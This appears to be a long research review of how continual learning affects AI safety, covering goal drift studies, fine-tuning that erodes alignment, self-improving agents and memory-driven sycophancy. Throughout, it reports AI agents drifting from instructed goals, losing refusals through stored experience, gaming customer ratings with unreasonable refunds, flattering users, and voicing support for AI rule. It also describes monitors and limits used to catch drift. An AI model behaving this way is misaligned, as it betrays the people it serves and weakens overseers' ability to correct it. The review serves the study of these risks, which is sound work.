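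Researchers disagree about whether agents will question their highest aims. An agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and developers may train it not to ask. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* argues in reply that planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worthwhile, so even an agent built purely for competence will have the habit of questioning goals. The essay acknowledges that this habit may not extend to the highest goals. It also takes seriously the possibility that agents will reflect on their aims and keep them because their training gave them good enough ones.

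Ngo also gives reasons to expect less systematization in AIs than in people. Human brains have tighter limits on size and data than artificial networks do, so AIs may have less need to simplify. People rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, which suggests that morality may be a special case. An agent could also settle each conflict between values in favor of whichever seemed stronger at the time, as people often do. Training can also make values narrower. If an AI that values resources in general trains only on tasks where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money.

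The evidence is too thin to settle this. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes several experiments. In one, researchers would train a model to pursue different goals in different contexts, then put it in a situation that triggers them all at once. In another, they would ask a model to revise a list of principles, give the revised list to a fresh copy, and repeat until a copy made no further changes. A list that survived this process would be a better choice for an agent that reflects on its principles. Both experiments seem feasible with current models, and the first would come closest to showing systematization as it happens.

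### Two studies of goal drift

Two studies from March 2026, by overlapping teams, measured something narrower, whether agents stick to the goal in their instructions over a long task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told a model to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to care about the environment. They calculated

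drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money invested in line with the goal − money invested against it) / total budget

so a fund with 80 percent of its money in line with the goal and 20 percent against it scores 0.2. A score of 0 means perfect adherence, and 1 means that the model has gone over to the other goal entirely.

Under this pressure alone, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest and weakest of the models, drifted noticeably over 30 steps. The others, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift. The researchers then had each of the other models take over the fund after GPT-4o-mini had run it for 30 steps. Each ran it for ten more steps with the full record of GPT-4o-mini's decisions in context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled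 to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

In a harder version, the instructions told the agent to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps of taking over. Most of the other models invested new money for profit but did not sell the environmental shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. The models could also have failed to notice that the old shares mattered, since stating the requirement more explicitly made GPT-5-mini recover fully in the simpler test.

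The models could also inherit drift from their own earlier steps. When the researchers changed the instructed goal from profit to lower emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. In a second setting, an emergency room where the instructions ranked insured patients first, most models recovered well from an inherited record. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from a model under pressure. So the effect depends a good deal on the task as well as the model.

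The other study, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), found that the direction of the pressure matters. The researchers gave coding agents 12 requests in a row in a realistic codebase. A standing instruction favoured one value over another, for example by telling the agent to skip a security check for speed. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the instruction, ranging from a colleague's suggestion to a notice about outside auditors. They ran each condition ten times and checked every answer for violations.

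| Instruction favours | Comments favour | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful raw data | Privacy | Violations go from none without comments to nearly all with them | Many violations | Some violations, none judged deliberate |
| Privacy | Useful raw data | Almost none | Almost none | Some deliberate violations |
| Speed | Security | 100% by the ninth request | Few | One run in ten violates throughout |
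| Security | Speed | Few | Few | Few |

GPT-5 mini and Haiku thus broke instructions that went against privacy or security much more readily than instructions that protected them. In a third comparison, both models were told to write passwords directly into the code and increasingly refused. This suggests that their trained values led them to depart from the instruction. If so, the shift is closer to a return to their starting character than to a gradual loss of it. That may be reassuring about these values, but Saebo and colleagues point out that someone who can edit the code could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following legitimate orders.

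A change of belief also explains part of the result. If an agent reads a notice that auditors have banned raw personal data, it may conclude that its employer no longer wants the old instruction followed. It would still be aiming to do what its employer wants.

In both studies the models' weights stayed fixed and the drift depended on text in the context. A new session with a clean context would have restored the original behaviour, so the studies are weaker evidence of value drift than a lasting change would be. They are still relevant to agents with memory, because memory can carry such text into the next session. A better test would let an agent write its own notes under pressure, then start a new session with those notes, a different user and no pressure. If the agent still favoured the wrong goal, even on tasks the notes didn't cover, forgetfulness or a mistaken belief about one employer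 would not explain it.

### What further training does to the weights

Changes to the weights last, and some affect behavior far beyond the training task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and praised the idea of AI ruling over humans in conversations unrelated to code. Training on similar code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The models therefore seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, as well as how to write it.

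Gulati and Raval found the same pattern in Gemma3-4B, a small open model that handles images, in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They trained adapters on narrow sets of harmful data, and the model also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. With their largest adapter, it scored 70.7 for misalignment on tests with images and 41.2 on tests with text alone, so a developer who tested only text would have underestimated the damage. The damage was substantial even when harmful examples made up just 10 percent of the training data.

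Those researchers chose harmful data on purpose, whereas Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied harmless data, which is closer to what most agents would learn from at work. They trained three models on four subjects in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each subject, they measured how often attacks got the models to comply with harmful requests.

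Some training examples may damage a model's safety training more than others. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's weights, and the gradient's length measures how strong the push is. Long gradients came mainly from questions that called for a very short answer, such as a single letter, where the safety-trained model would have written a paragraph. Although their content was harmless, these examples pushed the weights strongly against habits from the model's later training. Models trained on them ended up closer to their pretrained versions, which had no safety training.

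The remedy is to skip these examples. For each batch, the program discards examples with unusually high or low error, computes the gradients of the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median length. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
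| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random sample of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty for moving away from the safety-trained model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| O-LoRA, which keeps updates for different tasks from overlapping | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with gradients of middling length | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Training on a random sample also helped, so part of the improvement comes from using fewer examples, but selection helped considerably more. Selection reduced average task performance little or not at all, though it required 51 percent more computing. Training on the examples with the shortest gradients preserved safety even better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. These averages combine stages with very different results, especially for LLaMA. On a separate and more varied set of attacks, selection reduced LLaMA's rate from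 27.8 to 5.0 percent.

Bach and colleagues mainly measured refusals, and a model can lose the habit of refusing without gaining a new aim. In all these studies, people also chose the training data, whereas an agent in use would learn from its own experience. The experiments therefore show that further training can change a model's tendencies broadly and lastingly, but they provide less evidence about how often ordinary work would do so.

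### Defences and what researchers have measured

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes regular character training, perhaps daily, as the main defence for agents whose weights change. This training would steadily pull the agent towards a chosen character, which notes alone do not do. The closest measurement is only moderately encouraging. Gulati and Raval retrained their misaligned models on narrow sets of harmless data and, separately, tried steering the models' internal activity. Each method substantially reduced the misconduct but did not eliminate it.

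Byrnes doubts that character training would keep working on an agent that learned without limit. A model that describes itself as honest tends to act honestly because it learned from human writing that the two usually go together. The further its weights move from that starting point, the less reason we have to expect its behavior to match its self-description. This objection applies more strongly to an AGI that invents new sciences than to a coding agent that gets a small update every few hours.

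Readable memory lets people delete bad entries and lets a monitor watch what an agent chooses to remember, which may reveal its priorities better than its answers do. But the airline agent's line about trust would look harmless to most readers. For this reason, *angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends that agents reason in plain language about each memory they use, so that a monitor can see how the agent applies the memory as well as its contents. These claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and a test of whether monitors catch value drift in real notes would be very useful.

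Researchers have tested limits on change more than the other defences, with mixed results. In Gulati and Raval's experiments, smaller adapters produced less misalignment, which supports limiting how much an update can alter. But in the experiments by Bach and colleagues, a penalty on distance from the safety-trained model barely helped, and for Qwen3-4B the attack rate was slightly higher with it. A model can stay close to the original on average and still lose its refusals, because refusals make up a small part of what it does. The same caution applies to *Learning, Fast and Slow*, which combines changes to the instructions with changes to the weights. The method reduced the distance from the base model by up to 70 percent and lessened forgetting, but that doesn't show that the model's values stayed the same.

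Another proposal in *angles of attack for continual learning safety* limits the agent while it works instead of while it trains. The developer keeps the tested model alongside the one that has learned. The learned model writes until the total difference between its choices and the tested model's exceeds a fixed limit, and then the tested model takes over. Training under this rule might teach the learned model to depart from the tested model only where its experience matters most. The rule would still allow a few harmful choices, since a single word can determine whether an agent deletes a file.

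### Grades for the three classes

Shifting values get the grade "partial" overall, but the evidence differs between the classes of system.

| Class | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights with text memory | Partial, close to absent | In experiments, some models continue the drift in a record they inherit, but there is little evidence of lasting changes of aim in ordinary use, and deleting the text undoes the effect |
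| Weights updated after release | Partial | Live rewards taught Composer to avoid bad scores until Cursor changed the rewards, but these were coding habits rather than broad aims |
| Research prototypes | Partial | Further training can cause broad and lasting misconduct, mostly when researchers supply harmful data; agents that learn from their own use have so far shown changes in style and skill |

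## How agents build up skills without being told what to learn

In the studies of drift, people mostly decided what the agents worked on. A brain-like AGI would choose many of its own activities and learn from all of them. Some language-model agents already do a version of this by repeatedly proposing a task, attempting it, checking the result, storing what worked and reusing it later. How far such an agent directs its own learning depends on whether the model, a person who wrote a prompt, or a fixed program makes the decisions at each step.

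### Voyager's loop

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an early agent of this kind, to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools but have no set goal. The agent ran on GPT-4, whose weights never changed.

Suppose the agent is standing in a forest with some wood. GPT-4 receives a list of what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed, along with the researchers' instruction to discover "as many diverse things as possible" without trying anything too hard yet. It proposes making a wooden pickaxe, then writes a short program to make one, with the five most relevant programs from its library in its prompt. The game runs the program and returns messages, such as that the agent needs two more planks, and GPT-4 revises the code. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests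 what to change. Once the task is complete, the software around the model stores the program under a short description. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It was also the only agent to make a diamond tool, though it did so in only one of three runs. In a new world, starting with only its library of stored programs, it made a diamond pickaxe in 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it took 36 rounds and failed in one of the three runs.

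The choice of tasks mattered even more. Replacing GPT-4's proposals with a random order of tasks cut the number of items by 93 percent, while removing the check by the second copy cut it by 73 percent. But GPT-4 had read a great deal about Minecraft, so its ideas about what to try next came largely from human players. The agent taught itself to carry out a progression that people had already worked out. It also made mistakes that practice didn't correct, such as asking for a copper sword, which did not exist in the game.

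### Curiosity as an instruction and as a drive

If a brain-like AGI had a curiosity drive, its reward function would pay it to explore. One common version in reinforcement learning is

reward = task reward + β × prediction error

where the prediction error measures how wrong the world model was about what happened next, and β sets how much a surprise is worth. The agent goes where it predicts badly, learns to predict better, and moves on as the bonus fades. This has a well-known flaw. A screen showing random noise never becomes predictable, so the agent may watch it forever.

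Voyager explores because a sentence in its prompt tells GPT-4 to look for new things. GPT-4 gets no reward for finding them, and if the researchers had replaced that sentence with an order to build a house, the exploring would presumably have stopped at once. A brain-like AGI would stop more slowly if people deleted the reward for novelty from its code, because its value function would already rate exploration highly and would change only as new rewards corrected it. People can therefore redirect an agent like Voyager much more easily. But such an agent explores well only where its language model learned enough in training to guess what is worth trying.

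### Agents that write skill files or rewrite themselves

Many agents of 2026 store skills as files of written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested whether models can write useful skill files. A fresh agent received a task and a guide to writing skills, and had to write skill files for the task without solving it. Another fresh agent then attempted the task with those files. In all three set-ups, agents using these files scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than agents with no files, while files curated by people raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a smaller average loss from *SkillsBench*, 1.3 points across seven combinations of agent and model.

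This is a poor result for self-written skills, but the test left out the practice and checking that made Voyager work. The agent wrote advice before trying anything, and nobody tested the advice before storing it. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) points out that most studies measure only whether using a skill helps, not how the agent extracted it.

Agents that rewrite their own code test their changes. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with trials. The system starts with one simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive, and that agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its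 own code. The resulting agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The program favours agents that score well and have few descendants. As a simplified example, suppose an agent's chance of selection were proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of descendants. An agent that solved 40 percent of tasks and had three descendants would get a weight of 0.1, while one that solved 20 percent and had none would get 0.2. Low-scoring agents can therefore still be selected, which turned out to be useful because the line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

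The agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Its useful inventions included a more precise editing tool and a procedure for making several attempts and having a model pick the best. The gains carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used to produce them, with the original agent solving 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 percent. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent did all the rewriting, which suggests that agents that got better at coding also got better at improving agents.

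*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects results from similar systems. One of them, SICA, improved from 17 to 53 percent on a random sample of SWE-bench, and a 2026 system reached 78.3 percent on a set of 60 tasks. The models and task samples differ, so the higher figures don't necessarily reflect better methods of self-improvement. The newer systems do give the agent more ways to improve. Earlier systems had an agent learn from a single attempt, but in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) it can learn from its attempts at several tasks, or from how an agent of another lineage handled the same task. Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task.

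Voyager could add skills but could not change the loop that produced them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) argues that this restriction narrows what such an agent can discover. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed procedure for turning failures into proposals. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable, and their agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. These additions also helped on new tasks. After practising on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, the agents were better at producing agents that graded mathematics solutions.

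| Decision | Voyager | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | People, in a prompt | People, by choosing coding tests | People, by choosing tasks |
| What to try next | The model | The model, within a fixed procedure | The model, by a procedure it can rewrite |
| Whether it worked | A second copy of the model | Coding tests | Tests that people chose |
| What to store | A fixed program | A fixed program | A fixed program |
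| What to build on | A fixed program finds five skills and the model chooses among them | A fixed program | A fixed program in the main experiments |

The model gained control over how to improve, but people still set the criteria for improvement. The model's weights stayed fixed in all three systems. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

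### Generating, selecting and accumulating

The stricter test in Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) is whether an AI can generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them without limit. People can do this. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data.

A chess program can also improve without new data, because the rules determine who won. Proof assistants such as Lean can play the same role in mathematics, because they check every step of a proof. Byrnes accepted in 2025 that an AI with Lean could in theory keep getting better at proofs. But people built mathematics without Lean, relying on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together and make sense, which improves with practice. No comparable tool exists for checking work in law, military strategy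 or running a business.

A small calculation shows why the quality of selection matters so much. Let g be the share of new ideas that are sound, a the chance that the selector accepts a sound idea, and b the chance that it accepts an unsound one. Then

share of accepted ideas that are sound = ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

Suppose a fifth of new ideas are sound, and the selector accepts 90 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the unsound ones. Then 69 percent of the ideas it keeps are sound. If each idea relies on the one before, a chain of ten has only a 2.5 percent chance of being entirely sound. Cutting the acceptance rate for unsound ideas to 1 percent raises that chance to 65 percent, but a chain of a hundred still nearly always contains an error. With the proof checker Lean, the acceptance rate for unsound ideas is practically zero, so the chain can grow indefinitely. Human fields have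 no such selector, but they keep working because people go back and remove mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.

Byrnes's objection to the language models of January 2025 was that their judgements didn't accumulate, not that they couldn't judge ideas. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense drops it for good, but a model lost the realisation when its context ended. Memory has since weakened this objection. When Claude's dreaming process corrected the note about a building in Pokémon Red, it discarded a mistaken belief and kept the correction, as a person would, though on a very small scale.

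### The sealed box

In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world, running them for the equivalent of thousands of years, and then checking whether they have made scientific and technological progress comparable to humanity's since the Stone Age. He thinks such progress is fundamentally impossible for language models as we know them.

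Byrnes considers two ways language models might build up new sciences. They could keep textbooks on all of them in very long contexts, but he thinks models handle large bodies of interrelated ideas badly when nothing similar is in their weights. Or they could update their weights, but then something must decide which ideas to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right, errors would compound. Byrnes therefore argues that the selection would have to depend on what the ideas achieve, which would require consequentialist planning. Over the centuries, this selection would replace what the models had learned from people, including their human decency.

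A commenter replies by imagining a different box, which holds capable adults who can write but remember only the last hour. With obsessive note-taking, they might still invent almost anything. They would choose ideas by their consequences, but their social instincts would keep them from being ruthless. This is a good objection to the last step of Byrnes's argument, because selecting ideas by results doesn't by itself remove an agent's other values. It is less reassuring if the agent's values can also change, as they could if the same updates that stored new science could overwrite its safety training.

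### Whether a model can imitate learning

Byrnes argues that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating people who do it. Suppose a model reads the diaries of a thousand people who each spent a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He expects it to learn category theory and the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not the general process of making sense of a new subject.

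Byrnes's reason is that a month of study changes a person's brain through an enormous number of small steps, each of which builds on the last. A model with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activations as it reads. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where a learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run those steps, and a developer who does that is no longer relying on imitation.

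Byrnes illustrates this with a model trained only on text that doesn't draw on linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model could not extend the subject, though nobody has run this experiment. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrices, and the model would have to work from one idea to the next within the limited number of layers it uses to produce each token. Taking notes would not help, because the model would read them with the same lack of understanding.

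Critics reply that written reasoning removes the limit set by a model's number of layers. A model that works out what a matrix is can write an explanation, read it back, and start its next step from there. Reinforcement learning could also teach it to write explanations that suit it, for instance by rewarding notes that help with a later task. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no page of text can make eigenvectors clear to a reader who has to start from nothing each time.

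Another critic agrees that learning within the context won't be enough, but expects that small additions would be enough, such as occasionally fine-tuning the model on its own reasoning. The model would work out an idea slowly in text, and training would then put the idea into its weights so the model could build on it. Byrnes concedes that some system like this might work, but he would credit its learning to the program that collects the data and updates the weights. His argument is only about what imitation can do.

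That concession matters for hybrid agents because they can have such a program. His argument gives a reason to doubt that an agent with fixed weights could build a new science from notes alone, but almost no reason to doubt that an agent with notes and regular weight updates could.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

Byrnes also made a testable prediction in February 2026, writing that language models that get their abilities mainly from imitation will never figure things out far beyond their human training data. A year earlier, he could still write that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture.

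On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days after its release, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects a network with the least total weight. The problem had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they credited the main ideas entirely to the model 6.2 Astra, while they verified, simplified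 and clarified the work.

No human had found either result, so the models could not have copied them from their training data. This rules out any version of Byrnes's claim that limits language models to repeating what people have already worked out or going one small step further.

Lean supplied some of the selection for the Riemann proof, so the proof partly fits the case Byrnes had already allowed for. But Lean can only reject false steps. It can't identify which of countless true statements lead towards the Riemann hypothesis, so someone or something had to judge which approaches were promising. Some of that judgement came from Alpöge, who guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The spanning-tree result is better evidence that models have discernment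 of their own, because its authors describe their intellectual intervention as minimal.

He could also reply that models trained with heavy reinforcement learning no longer get their abilities mainly from imitation. That would protect the prediction but weaken his broader expectation that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI rather than from modified language models. The proofs make modified language models look considerably more likely to reach superintelligence.

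They are weaker evidence about the sealed box because people had already posed the Riemann hypothesis, agreed on what would count as a proof, and spent more than 150 years developing tools for it. Building a new field means deciding which questions are worth asking, inventing concepts, dropping the ones that fail, and relying on the rest for years. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists make a related point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepting that AI can solve major problems but describing this as a proxy for understanding.

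Researchers could test this with a smaller box by giving a group of agents Lean, a shared memory and a year without human help, and letting them choose their own questions. If their later theorems depended on concepts they had invented in the first months, and mathematicians found those concepts worth learning, Byrnes would be wrong about accumulation in mathematics. The same result in economics or military strategy would be stronger evidence against him, because nothing in those fields could check the agents' work as reliably as Lean checks proofs.

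### What stored experience does to caution

Because skills are about how to get things done, they can make an agent less inclined to refuse. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with fixed weights. The agents first did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and stored short lessons from them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests, with the three most relevant lessons in context.

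Every model carried out more of the harmful requests than before. To check whether the longer prompt caused the increase, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra description of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that five of the models carried out.

| Model | No stored experience | With stored experience | Equally long prompt without experience |
|---|---|---|---|
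| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the increase. The researchers read the cases in which GPT-4o had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour on the web. They attributed half to ordinary step-by-step routines and nearly all the rest to actions that are harmless in most settings but dangerous in some. Retrieving more lessons made the agents less safe, and the effect showed no sign of fading in runs of more than 800 steps.

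Storing refusals as well reduced the problem, but the agents then refused more harmless requests. These agents seem to imitate whatever is most common in their memory, whether acting or refusing. The effect looks more like a habit than a new aim, and deleting the memory should remove it. But ordinary work produces far more examples of acting than of refusing, so deployed agents would tend to drift towards acting.

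Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of drawing lessons from software tasks, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9 percent.

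Agents also learned to take shortcuts from memory. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned that refunds earn good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which past success favoured a bad action, such as calming a patient who needed urgent treatment. Leading models chose the bad action in more than 60 percent of cases, but never did so without the memories. Because the researchers designed these histories to mislead, the figure shows how easily memory can mislead a model but doesn't estimate how often that would happen in practice.

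Reusing tools carried a similar risk. Eight models each did 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair invited the model to make a tool, and the second gave it a chance to use that tool somewhere more sensitive. For example, a script that unpacks archives is harmless until someone supplies an archive that overwrites system files. On average, 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely. Checking tools when the agent makes them would catch only some of these cases, because in roughly half of them the tool was sound and the agent used it carelessly.

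The experiment closest to the brain-like design used Absolute-Zero, a training method in which a model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them and learns from the results by updating its weights. The models became gradually less safe during this training, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. A later round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its rate before Absolute-Zero training.

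The grade for self-directed skill-building is "partial". Agents now propose tasks, judge results and build on earlier skills, but they combine all three mainly in research systems, where people still set the goal and usually the test for success.

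## How copies of one model grow apart, and what spreads between them

Agents that keep learning from their work learn different things because each does different work. Suppose a pharmacist and a crime novelist each use a copy of the same assistant for six months. The pharmacist likes short answers and corrects errors about doses. The novelist enjoys praise and discusses poisonings for a plot. If both then ask how much of a common painkiller would be dangerous, the answers may differ in tone, detail and caution, even though both copies run on identical weights.

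### Instructions, memories and adapters

Most of this difference comes from text. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *PersistBench* that chat assistants increasingly store what they have learned about a user as short statements and insert them at the start of every new conversation. *DyadMem* (2026) adds memories of how a particular agent should work with a particular user. The 20 models it tested used such memories well when researchers supplied the right ones, but did much worse when they had to record and retrieve the memories themselves. Two people with the same habits could therefore end up with different assistants if the assistants happened to record different things.

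Developers can also adapt a model's weights to each user. *SPRInG* (2026) tests a method that keeps updating them as the user changes. The paper divides people's writing into five periods and finds that topics, wording and style differ more between the first and last periods than between random samples of the same person's writing.

| What differs between copies | Tone | Knowledge | Deference | Refusals |
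|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Can set a style at once | Add whatever the text states | Can ask for blunt criticism or encouragement | Can forbid topics, or describe a setting that makes a request look legitimate |
| Memory or profile | Records the style a user likes | Adds facts about the user, and guesses | Reveals what the user would like to hear | Can supply an innocent reason for a harmful request |
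| Adapter | Can make a style habitual | Can add knowledge and damage older knowledge | Can make agreement habitual | Can weaken refusals, even after harmless training |

### Measuring how far a copy has moved

A simple test puts the same fixed questions to the copy and the original:

disagreement rate = questions they answer differently / questions asked

Some disagreement is noise, because a model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently each time. Testers need to run the original twice to measure this noise. The rate of disagreement with the original also doesn't show how often copies disagree with each other. If two copies each disagree with the original on 10 percent of questions, they may disagree with each other on anywhere from none to 20 percent of them.

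KL divergence, the quantity that developers use as a penalty in reinforcement learning, can detect changes too small to alter an answer. Testers can apply it to the two models' probabilities for the next token and average the result over a fixed set of prompts. Suppose the original would answer a question "yes" with 90 percent probability and "no" with 10 percent, and the copy's figures are 60 and 40. Both models' likeliest answer is "yes", so they agree, but the distance on this prompt is

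0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.1) = 0.31

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, used this distance to track three open models of about a billion parameters each, small enough to run on a laptop and be adapted to its owner. They trained one adapter per model on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task: classifying central-bank statements by their stance on interest rates, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems. After each task, they saved a checkpoint, tested it on all three tasks, and measured its distance from the original model on prompts not used in training.

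| Model | Distance after each task | Average accuracy on all three tasks, after each task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.0, 3.7, 8.0 | 52.2%, 43.8%, 32.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.5, 0.4, 3.3 | 52.4%, 61.0%, 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.5, 0.7, 3.8 | 53.7%, 57.8%, 48.5% |

Gemma averaged about 40 percent before any training and finished below that. Training on arithmetic lowered all three models' arithmetic scores by 11 to 21 points. The training examples gave only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the intermediate steps.

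The distance was a useful but unreliable warning sign of lower accuracy. Across 18 checkpoints, including runs with the tasks in reverse order, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.68. In the reversed runs alone, the correlation was only −0.29, which could easily be chance. Qwen's distance rose about ninefold after the arithmetic stage while its average accuracy fell by only two points.

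The order of training also mattered. Trained on the same examples, Gemma finished at 32.0 percent in the original order and 40.7 percent in the reverse order. Two owners who taught their laptops the same things in a different order might therefore get noticeably different assistants. But Paula and colleagues used standard tasks instead of personal data, and didn't measure flattery, refusals or values.

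### How a user's history changes the answers

Researchers have studied flattery more closely in models that use text memories. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from forum posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as flattering only if it suggested no fault.

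Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro flattered in 30 percent of replies and Claude Sonnet 4 in 36 percent. A memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised Gemini's rate by about 45 percentage points and Claude's by about 33, whereas the chats themselves added only 12 and 2. Neither changed GPT 5.1's rate significantly. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the models to personalise their answers, which may explain much of the difference between the profile and the chats. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more flattering after long conversations that contained nothing about the user, so some of the effect may come from the length of the context.

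Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found another reason why a memory can do more harm than the conversation it came from. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, stored the conversations in three commercial memory systems, and then asked a related question with a known answer. The table shows the disagreement rate on questions GPT-5.2 answered correctly without any history, which is how often it abandoned the correct answer.

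| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 5.1% | 41.3% |
| Memories from MemOS | 4.3% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 5.2% | 18.4% |

Mem0's memories for the moral dilemmas averaged 47 tokens. The systems tended to keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, answers switched to the user's wrong option at almost the same rate whether the assistant had originally supported the user or pushed back. If the user had admitted the mistake, however, the share that switched fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent. Memories of correct beliefs also corrected 72 to 87 percent of wrong moral answers. Memory therefore seems to pull a copy towards whatever its user believed. Storing the assistant's side of the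 conversation as well reduced the harm.

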